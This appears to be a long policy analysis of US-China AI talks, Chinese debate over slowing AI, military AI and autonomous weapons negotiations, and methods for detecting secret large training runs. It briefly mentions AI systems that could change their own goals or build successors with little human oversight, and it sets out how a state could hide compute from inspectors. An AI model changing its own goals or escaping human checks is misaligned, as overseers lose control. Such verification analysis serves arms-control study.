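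China's account of the Xi-Trump meeting doesn't mention guardrails. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. This was Xi's proposal, and Xinhua does not list it among the leaders' agreements. The longer Chinese-language report by 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, adds that Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". It uses this American term when reporting Trump's remarks, but the ordinary Chinese word for AI when reporting Xi's.

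| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Talks, September | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November | Trump: guardrails are good, at least at a minimum level | Xi: guard against safety risks, keep AI under human control |

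The September agreement is well established, because both governments published nearly the same text. The November agreement is much less certain. Two leaders apparently agreed in conversation that some safeguards would be good, and one of them described this on television. This agreement doesn't require anyone to do anything, so a government could not break it.

Bessent described a more specific understanding the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. He didn't explain how either side would check compliance.

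### The advisers in Hong Kong

The fullest Chinese response to the slowdown debate came from Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a committee that advises the government on AI strategy. "Development is paramount," he said at a conference in Hong Kong on 2 December. Faisal also quotes him as saying that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another".

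Gao did accept some restrictions, which he said should apply to systems that could go beyond their original design limits or change their own goals. Kanchwala reports that much of the discussion was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help, and that the panellists agreed the industry was already dealing with it. This is very close to what Amodei most wants to slow. Gao and Amodei may disagree less about which systems are dangerous than about whether to slow other AI development while nobody can reliably identify the dangerous ones. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that the companies building leading models might not know in advance when one would cross the limits set for it. If Xue is right, Gao's narrower restriction would be hard to apply in time.

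Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected to powerful figures with vested interests deciding how fast AI should develop. He preferred to leave the pace to evidence and the market, with strict safety rules like those in civil aviation and a legal duty to report accidents. He also wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. This practical suggestion would fill the gap in the September agreement.

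The two governments should have met again by then, since they had promised an exchange by the end of November. Kanchwala describes the status of the talks and the channel as unclear, and reports that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. If the exchange didn't take place, both governments missed their own first deadline, and there is no public evidence of which was responsible.

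Gao, Gong and Xue are advisers and academics who can influence policy but can't announce it. Their views are useful mainly because senior people in China rarely discuss a slowdown in public at such length, and because the three disagreed a little.

### Cheap words and costly acts

Nearly all of this record consists of statements, and most are consistent with more than one plan. Xi can say that AI must stay under human control whether he intends to limit Chinese laboratories or to fund them without restraint. In Shenzhen, Trump praised guardrails on the same day he promised to block strong regulation.

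Acts that require a sacrifice are better evidence of a government's intentions than talk, because a government that didn't mean what it said would usually avoid them. To use invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that Beijing would accept a real limit on training. If a willing government would talk about AI safety 95% of the time and an unwilling one 80% of the time, such talk should raise the estimate only to about 23%. If a willing government would let foreign experts into a data centre 40% of the time and an unwilling one 4% of the time, a single visit should raise it to about 71%.

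Spending, access to sites, and stopping something valuable would be especially useful evidence of Beijing's intentions. China's spending suggests it wants more AI, though most of it would look the same whether the aim was better factories or superintelligence. Beijing has not invited foreign inspectors into its data centres. It also isn't known to have halted a training run on safety grounds, but a closed government could do that without telling anyone, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

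The clearest example of a pause that put a developer at a disadvantage comes from an American company, Anthropic. According to Faisal, Amodei revealed in November that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. Altman said that OpenAI had also slowed its internal work, at a "real competitive cost". These delays are better evidence than an essay, but they are imperfect. Anthropic might have wanted some of its delay anyway, because better security also protects it from theft, and outsiders have only the two companies' own accounts of the delays.

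Chinese executives would find it harder to do the same publicly. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech, and within two weeks the authorities had halted the stock market listing of his company Ant Group. That example could deter a laboratory head who thought the national AI strategy was reckless from saying so. The lack of a Chinese counterpart to Amodei is therefore weak evidence that nobody in Chinese AI companies shares his worries.

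### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

People who say that China is racing can mean that it wants a strong AI industry, that its companies are trying to build AI that is better than any human expert, or that its leaders have decided to build such AI before the United States does, whatever the risk. The first is plainly true. The dispute is over the other two, especially the claim about the leaders.

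Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, makes the best-known case against the idea in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argues that the race to superintelligence began as a Western story about China, without good evidence that China was taking part, and that the story could come true if each side believed it and sped up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him accepting that AI might at some point let the leading state keep its advantage indefinitely, and he doesn't claim that a race would be harmless or pointless.

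A government has a strong reason to race only if it believes something like what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine. This doctrine holds that the first state or company to build superintelligence will use it to speed up its own research, pull further and further ahead, and then be able to disarm everyone else. In support of it, they most often quote Amodei, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who all work in the United States. That fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of where the idea came from. But a survey that relies mainly on English-language sources would find mostly Western believers even if the doctrine were popular in Beijing.

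The AI Plus plan supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. It sets targets for the use of AI, such as having AI agents and smart devices in wide use across more than 70% of the economy and society by 2027, rather than for reaching a certain level of intelligence. Chinese companies give away many of their best models, which does not fit well with seeking a permanent lead. Beijing also turned down American chips that would have helped its laboratories in the short run, which it probably would not have done if it expected the next two or three years to decide everything.

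The evidence on the other side comes mostly from companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in February 2025 that AGI was now the company's primary objective, and seven months later he called superintelligence the ultimate goal. DeepSeek's founder has also said he is aiming for AGI. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to AGI in April 2023, although the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, such as an ordinary chatbot. AI Plus also covers automating scientific research, which could include AI research.

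Executives' statements call for as much skepticism in China as in the United States. Wu was announcing a large investment plan at the time, and an ambitious goal helps sell such a plan to shareholders. But Alibaba did back the words with money, promising to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Amazon, by comparison, said in February 2026 that it expected to invest about $200 billion in that year alone. Neither figure is entirely for AI, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

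Chinese companies have much less money and can't buy the best chips, so they would spend less even if they were racing as hard as they could. Ó hÉigeartaigh's supporters can cite the spending gap as a sign that China isn't racing, but it is evidence about intent only after allowing for what the companies could afford. It would also help to know how they divide their compute. Justin Lin said in January that serving customers took up most of his team's compute at Alibaba. That suggests a business under commercial pressure rather than an all-out attempt to reach superintelligence, but it is only one engineer's account of one company.

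State action would be stronger evidence. A government that had decided to race would probably gather scarce chips and the best researchers into one or two laboratories, as the Manhattan Project did with physicists. There is no public sign of this in China, where companies compete for chips, staff and customers. Such a project could be secret, but it would be hard to take thousands of chips and well-known engineers from these companies without anyone noticing.

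On balance, by 2026 some Chinese companies were trying to build superintelligence, much like their American competitors, and the government was helping them without having clearly adopted the goal. Ó hÉigeartaigh may well be right about how the story began, but the description has become less accurate for Chinese companies. It still fits the Chinese state fairly well. This difference between the companies and the state matters for a slowdown because a government that mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals would lose less from a limit on the largest training runs than one that had staked its future on winning the race to superintelligence.

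### The same test for Washington

Trump's refusal to slow down was blunter than China's. In November, according to BigGo Finance, he said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control and suppress AI. We can infer little from Chinese officials' softer language, since they can use it without changing what they do.

In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). This shows that the US government was willing to interrupt a leading company's business. But like China's registration system, the action affected the release of finished models rather than the training of new ones.

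The US government can also see top models up to 30 days before their release, under a framework that is officially voluntary. The Information reported in November that the Trump administration was refusing to release details of the framework, so outsiders can't tell what the government tests for or what would make a model fail. China is more open about its test criteria, because anyone can read the standard for its chatbot assessments, including the number of questions and the pass marks. Neither government routinely publishes the results for individual models.

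Washington is also secretive about testing, so secrecy doesn't prove bad intentions. A better explanation in both countries is that officials don't want to help hackers, embarrass companies or limit their own freedom to decide. Washington's secrecy is easier to challenge, though. American reporters found out about the refusal and published it, and the new Congress can demand documents when it meets in January.

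## What can be known about military AI in China and Russia

China's AI rules don't cover the systems its armed forces build, and a pause on frontier models might not cover most of them either. Military AI includes software that sorts intelligence, recommends targets or steers drones. It also includes autonomous weapons, a term that usually means weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Every government keeps some of this work secret. Much of what outsiders know comes from the Chinese military's published procurement documents and, for Russia, from wreckage in Ukraine.

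| Source | Can show | Can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement notices | What a unit wanted and who won the contract | Secret purchases, or whether the product works |
| Patents and papers | What researchers are trying to do | Whether the armed forces adopted it |
| Parades and exercises | That the hardware exists | How much it does without an operator |
| Recovered weapons | Components, and sometimes software | How many exist, or what the software did in a given attack |
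| Official doctrine | What leaders want officers to prepare for | What units can do now |

Parades are probably the weakest of these sources, because displaying an aircraft on a truck doesn't show that it can fly itself. In September 2025 China paraded underwater drones, unmanned ground vehicles and combat aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

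Doctrine is also an uncertain guide to what China's military can do. Chinese military writers have said for years that war is becoming "intelligentized", meaning that AI will shape every part of it. In 2024, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found many experts worried that their military lacked good data, reliable networks and trustworthy AI. The leadership may want something its own specialists don't think they can deliver yet.

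### What the Chinese military buys

The main study of Chinese military AI contracts is CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, named after Beijing's policy of using civilian technology for defence. The researchers collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded by the People's Liberation Army in 2023 and 2024. Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US* reports that 1,560 organisations won at least one contract, and that the researchers looked closely at the 338 that won more than one. They sorted these into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", mostly newer firms that report no state ownership.

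Nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, and two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. They made up almost three-quarters of the 338 repeat winners, so they averaged only about three contracts each. CSET still concludes that state-owned enterprises lead the market. It also found that some research institutions without well-documented defence links won contracts for products with clear military uses. A foreign chip seller that checks its customers against a list of known defence companies would miss some of these suppliers.

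The notices show a broad effort, but they are a poor measure of how fast it is growing. An earlier CSET study found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, or about one in 200. The later figure of 2,857 is about eight times as large, but it covers two years, and the earlier sample also included purchases by state-owned arms companies. Some of the difference could also come from changes in what the PLA publishes or in what it calls AI.

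Requests for proposals, in which a unit describes what it would like to buy, reveal more about the military's aims. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examined thousands of them from the same two years and found that the PLA was seeking AI for every domain of warfare. According to The Decoder, the requests included tools for tracking ships, finding targets, coordinating drone swarms and making deepfakes. The requests are good evidence of intent but much weaker evidence of ability, because a unit that asks for a drone swarm either doesn't have one or isn't satisfied with the one it has.

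### DeepSeek in the barracks

The best public evidence that the PLA uses commercial AI models also comes from tenders. In 2025 Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek's models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to BusinessWorld. Reuters also found demand for Huawei's chips, but it could not verify all the tenders it had seen. The Jamestown Foundation identified hundreds of tenders involving DeepSeek, most of them won by private companies.

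A tender that names DeepSeek might be for a weapon or for a program that summarises reports. Publicly described uses are similarly varied. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to carry out support missions on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Both claims come from the systems' developers, and the speed of the assessments is useful only if they are also good.

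None of this shows that DeepSeek works for the military. Its models are open-weight, so a PLA unit can download them without the company's permission. In 2024 researchers with links to the PLA described a military chatbot they had built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and nobody took this as a sign that Meta was arming China. But open weights do allow the PLA to have a model almost as good as China's best civilian one at very little cost, even if it never trains its own.

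### Russian drones in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces have shot down or recovered thousands of Russian drones, which makes Russia's weapons easier to study than China's. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of the V2U, an attack drone that it said could search for and select targets by itself. The drone contained a Chinese-made minicomputer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small processor designed for robots. The agency wants other countries to stop such parts from reaching Russia, so it has a reason to make the drone sound dangerous. But it published pictures of the components, which other experts can check.

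A processor like the one in the V2U drone can recognise vehicles in a video feed and compare the ground below with stored images, so the drone can navigate when satellite signals are jammed. Its presence shows that the V2U could choose its own targets, but not whether the software or a person chose the target in a particular attack. Establishing that would require the drone's flight records or its software, and an explosion usually destroys both.

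Both sides more commonly use a much simpler form of autonomy. An operator picks a target on a screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last stretch of the flight, when jamming often cuts the radio link. Both armies also fly large numbers of drones on long fibre-optic cables, which can't be jammed. The cables limit a drone's range and snag on trees, so commanders would have less reason to use them if autonomous targeting already worked reliably.

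ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports a similar assessment by activists, who say drones that can strike independently have been used in select instances in conflict zones but are not yet widespread. These activists want a treaty, so they have little reason to understate the problem.

Russian manufacturers and officials have often promised more than their machines delivered. In 2018 the Uran-9, a small remote-controlled tank, took part in the Victory Day parade in Moscow. The same year a Russian military research institute reported that operators testing it in Syria had lost contact with it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. In early 2023 Dmitry Rogozin, a former head of Russia's space agency, said that a robot called Marker would automatically find and destroy Western tanks in Ukraine. There is no public evidence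 that it ever destroyed one.

Russia's programme can still do harm even though it performs worse than advertised. The V2U got far less publicity than Marker but is probably more important, because it is cheap and Russia has used it in combat. It also needs only a small computer, so an embargo on data-centre chips or a limit on training frontier models would do little to stop it.

### What the three governments say about limits

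On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on whether to call for negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted in favour, nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against.

Russia's opposition is long-standing, but the American vote was a change. When the committee voted on an earlier resolution about these weapons in 2023, the United States voted in favour, while Russia was one of five countries that voted against and China one of eight that abstained, according to the United Nations. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States also supported a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 but, after a change of administration, which was the main difference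 between the two votes, opposed a similar one in 2025 on the grounds that it might lead to centralised global control of the technology.

China's position is harder to determine because its Ministry of Foreign Affairs supports negotiating a legally binding agreement "when the conditions are mature" but does not define "mature". The United States prefers to let each country set its own controls under existing humanitarian law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. Løvold reports that the United States and Russia both favour voluntary guidelines.

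The governments took these positions to Geneva in November, for a conference of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Early in the week a clear majority supported negotiating a binding agreement by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text then changed:

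1. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
2. By Friday afternoon, the proposal was for a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law.
3. At about two on Saturday morning, it was to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which might or might not be binding.
4. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

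The conference adopted this last version on 21 November. Governments will therefore start drafting rules and have until 2028 to finish, but they have not agreed that the rules will be binding. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and is clearly disappointed. Still, the final wording is public, and news agencies described the outcome in much the same way.

Washington and Moscow wanted similar things but behaved differently. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that diplomats told the Guardian Russia was deliberately stalling, while the American delegates were looking for a text everyone could accept. But the American delegation had also proposed taking five years and remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

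The positions countries took did not closely follow their form of government. Egypt, an authoritarian state, had called for negotiations with a fixed deadline, and China and Iran said they were willing to accept a new protocol. Bot Mutiny reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea were among the countries that resisted a binding law. France and Germany had, however, called in October for a strict mandate to negotiate. Countries with advanced arms industries were generally more reluctant, with China the main exception.

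Supporting a binding treaty may have carried little risk for China, since anyone following the talks could expect Russia to block it before China had to obey it. That doesn't show China was insincere, but its support would be much better evidence of sincerity if its vote had been the deciding one.

### How to support a ban and keep building

A government can also safely support a ban on autonomous weapons if it defines them so narrowly that its own weapons don't count. In 2018 China told the Geneva talks that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development or production. In a paper that year, it listed five characteristics of the weapons it meant, and few real weapons would have all five. Russia and the United States use other definitions. The table applies each country's definition to a single-use drone that flies to an area, finds a vehicle and attacks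 it without further instructions.

| Government | Definition of an autonomous weapon | Would the drone count? |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | Lethal, free of human control throughout, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect | Almost certainly not, especially if an operator can call it back |
| Russia, in papers for the talks | A fully autonomous unmanned device, other than ordnance, that carries out missions without any operator involvement | Probably not, since a single-use drone can be called ordnance |
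| United States, 2023 directive | A weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator | Yes, but the directive permits such weapons |

The American definition is the broadest, but the United States doesn't propose to ban the weapons it covers. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a review by senior officials before most autonomous weapons go ahead, but it lets those officials decide what is appropriate. The result is similar to that of China's position, which would prohibit almost nothing because it defines the weapons so narrowly.

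A shared definition would make this harder. In September 2026 all 128 parties agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), although campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. Agreeing on a definition doesn't settle which of these weapons, if any, countries must give up.

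The understanding on human involvement that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit has the same weakness. It covers only what he called "major military actions" (quoted in Faisal (2026), *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). A drone that destroys one truck is presumably not a major action, and neither government has said how many drones an action must involve to count as major. Both could keep building everything they are building now without violating the understanding.

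### American programmes and the charge of escalation

Much more is public about American military AI. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and said publicly that it was meant to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The programme had delivered only hundreds by the deadline, so Russia is not alone in overpromising. The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomy. China publishes its total defence budget but no comparable figure for AI.

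The United States also buys commercial models, and more openly than China does. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A dozen tenders that mention DeepSeek seem modest by comparison, though the PLA may well have many others it doesn't publish.

Open states also account for the largest known use of AI in targeting. Bot Mutiny cites the Guardian's report that Israel and the United States have used AI-enabled targeting in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, and that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. These systems help people find and choose targets, so they are not autonomous weapons under any of the three definitions. But the same report, citing investigative journalists, says the US military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If ten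 officers shared the work, each would have 36 seconds per decision. A person would be involved, as the Shenzhen understanding requires, but might have little time to do more than approve what the software recommends.

If escalation means building and using more military AI, the evidence supports the charge against China, Russia and the United States. Rivalry also seems to be part of the cause, since the Pentagon named China as the reason for Replicator, and jamming in Ukraine gives each side a reason to make its drones less dependent on operators. There is less evidence that governments are handing the decision to kill over to machines. The V2U is a worrying sign, but public evidence of machines choosing their own targets is still limited to a few cases.

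None of these activities is unique to authoritarian states. A clearer difference is who can object to them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, an American programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google did not renew the contract. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, but the dispute took place in public and in the courts. No Chinese or Russian company is known to have refused its own military in this way.

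Outsiders may also come to know less about China's military AI. Analysts already use the PLA's procurement notices to argue for tighter chip controls, as in Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026), which gives the PLA a reason to publish fewer. If the number of notices fell, outsiders would struggle to tell whether China was buying less military AI or advertising fewer of its purchases.

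## Whether a secret AI programme could be detected

Outsiders would find it easier to check a limit on large training runs than a limit on military AI, because large runs need much more equipment. A programme as big as those of the leading American companies would be very hard to hide, even in China. One with a tenth of their computing power might stay hidden for a year or more. How much that matters depends largely on where the agreement sets its limit. Nobody has yet had to search for a forbidden training run, so these judgements are based on engineering estimates.

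### What a large training run needs

A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would draw about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the equipment and the cooling. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives a similar estimate of about 70 megawatts for the chips alone and about 150 for the site, or up to 200 with denser hardware.

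Newer chips do more work for the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, as having computing equipment that draws 946 megawatts and matches 1.112 million H100s, or about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. On that hardware, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 85 megawatts, or roughly 100 if cooling and other losses add a fifth. A site full of Huawei chips would need more, because they use more electricity for the same work.

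A secret copy of Colossus 2 would need about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which the operator must remove with large chillers or cooling towers. The site also needs staff. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and many such faults need a technician on site. Teague and colleagues consider the seabed an unlikely hiding place largely for this reason. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, lists researchers, data-centre operators, cooling technicians and hardware sellers among the people who would know something about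 a site.

How large a secret site would have to be depends on what the agreement forbids. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The lowest limit is 10²⁴, which would have forbidden DeepSeek's R1. The highest is 10²⁷, which would probably have allowed Grok 4. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach each limit, assuming that an H100-equivalent does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum.

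| H100-equivalents | Power at 1.4 kW each | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 4 weeks | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 7 hours | 9 to 10 months |
| 1,000,000 | 1,400 MW | 42 minutes | 4 weeks |

Under the highest limit, inspectors could ignore any site much smaller than 100,000 H100-equivalents unless several were being used together, but under the lowest they would have to consider thousands of ordinary-looking buildings.

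### The main methods of checking

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) names four ways to check on AI developers: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that reports what it has done, and protection for whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is much more detailed. It draws on 18 expert interviews and describes six largely independent "layers", each of which could in principle verify a whole agreement by itself. The layers are listed in the last six rows of the table.

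| Method | Detects | Misses | Ready today? | Needs the host state's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Large sites, construction, waste heat | Small sites, the number of chips and their use | Yes | No |
| Chip accounting | New chips that go missing | Chips made or smuggled before the count began | Partly, from sales records | Yes, for chips made there |
| Inspections | Chips at the sites inspectors visit | Places they can't enter | Yes | Yes |
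| Security features in chips | What each chip is doing | Chips that lack the features, or that a state has tampered with | No | Yes |
| Network taps between chips | Work that differs from the declaration | Undeclared sites | No | Yes |
| Power meters and other sensors | Computing that doesn't add up | Small discrepancies, undeclared sites | Not reliably | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that staff know | Small, loyal teams | Yes, with some preparation | Yes, for legal protection at home |
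| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Skilled liars | Yes | Yes |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Hard to predict | Yes | No |

Only satellites and spies can operate without any permission from the host. The methods that show what chips are doing all require access to the site, and most still need years of development.

### Images from space

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations as three features that distinguish AI data centres in satellite images. Cooling equipment is probably the most useful. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that analysts can combine images of the chillers with permits and hardware specifications to estimate a site's capacity fairly precisely. In a closed country, they would often have to work without the permits.

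The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested satellite monitoring on one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Tennessee, and found that company announcements did not always match what was on the ground. It also includes an Alibaba data centre in northern China, which was photographed without needing Beijing's permission. But satellite images can't show the chips inside a building, and the visible features of data centres vary from place to place. In hot countries, for instance, the substation may be indoors.

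Infrared images can also help show whether a site is running. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* says the company's satellite images can distinguish details 3.5 metres across and reveal when the cooling starts up, often before any announcement. DataCentreNews UK reports that a planned group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. SatVu sells these images, so its claims need independent testing, though the basic physics is not in doubt.

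Whether a secret AI programme could be detected depends mainly on the size of its data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, when nobody is trying to hide them. A data centre of that size usually has cooling towers, which would look too large for the building. At about 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at about 100 kilowatts the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container.

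The 10-megawatt threshold is uncertain because it comes from a single study, in which a program that searches satellite images found every test site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies with better cameras may do better, but a government that disguised a site would make it harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although concealing that many would be difficult.

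Electricity records could narrow the search, since data centres draw a high and nearly constant load, but other businesses, such as cryptocurrency mines, do too. The US government has identified 137 of these mines in the United States, some using as much as 500 megawatts. A foreign government would also need the local utility's records, which in China it would have to request from the state.

### Counting chips

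In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret buildings. A single training run can be split across many buildings, but every advanced chip comes from one of a few factories. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a registered data centre, where other inspectors would check that it had arrived and stayed.

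This would work well for chips from Taiwan and South Korea. It would work for Huawei's chips only if Beijing let inspectors into SMIC's factories. China would probably find a secret chip factory much harder to build than a secret data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think a hidden factory could not produce frontier AI chips today, because the process is too large and complex.

A chip could also report its location. It would exchange signals with several servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly where it was. Inspectors would not need to enter the building, and the owner would not have to reveal the exact address. But the chip would have to prove its identity with a secret digital key, and a government that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says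 that current chips would probably not withstand an attack by a state.

### Inspectors and monitoring at declared sites

Scher and Thiergart say physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to show that nobody removed any. The agreement would also need to allow challenge inspections, which are visits at short notice to places the host has not declared. Without them, inspectors could miss a hidden programme, as the IAEA did in Iraq before 1991.

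Even if inspectors know that the chips are still there, they also need to check what the chips are doing. One way is to account for the chips' computing time. The operator declares every job, and inspectors rerun a sample on a computer that both sides trust and check that the results match. They then compare the total declared computing with the site's power use to see whether any chips were running undeclared jobs.

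Small gaps in what inspectors can account for matter at a very large site. If they could account for 95% of the computing power at a site with a million H100-equivalents, the remaining 5% would equal 50,000 H100s. In a year those could do about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, more than Grok 4's training is thought to have taken. That margin could be acceptable under an agreement with a limit of 10²⁷ operations, but not under one with a limit of 10²⁴.

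Cruder controls would need less precision. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer customers' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. If both sides had agreed to a full stop, inspectors could simply check that the chips were switched off.

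Baker and colleagues suggest limiting what inspectors learn by using chips that let an outsider run an approved test on a model and see only the result. The British government's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic. The approach is promising, but a pilot with a willing company is a much easier test than an agreement between rivals who might try to break into each other's hardware.

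In 2024 the necessary monitoring devices were expected within about two years, and in 2026 they still were. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that developers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Astral Codex Ten's July 2026 blog post *Introducing Plan A* gives one to two years for a broader set of monitoring technology. The estimates don't cover exactly the same equipment, but a government negotiating now should plan to start with human inspectors.

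### Spies and insiders

Intelligence agencies could look for stolen documents, intercepted messages, unusual purchases or well-known engineers who have stopped publishing. They can do this without an agreement and would continue under one. Their findings are harder to use in public, because revealing the evidence may expose the source. Baker and colleagues also point out that third parties can't easily check such findings. China and the United States would each have little reason to accept an accusation from the other based on a secret intercept.

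Whistleblowers can reveal what cameras cannot, such as what a model was for and who ordered the work. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes among the options closest to ready because they need no new technology. Employees would need a safe way to contact inspectors, protection from punishment and perhaps a reward. Inspectors could also interview staff and compare their accounts for contradictions. How well either method works depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

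### How much could stay hidden, and for how long

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate a rough upper limit on hidden computing worldwide. They start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, 15.7 million of which Epoch had traced to the companies that own them. They expect that more work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. Only 1.12 million of the 4.5 million are attributed to China, so Beijing would have at least as much reason as Washington to ask where the untraced chips are.

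Knowing who owns AI chips does not reveal where they are. When Epoch AI mapped individual sites, it located only about 15% of the world's chips, though it looked for just the largest sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that even when researchers understand an American data centre perfectly, they may not know which AI company is using it, because some rental deals are secret.

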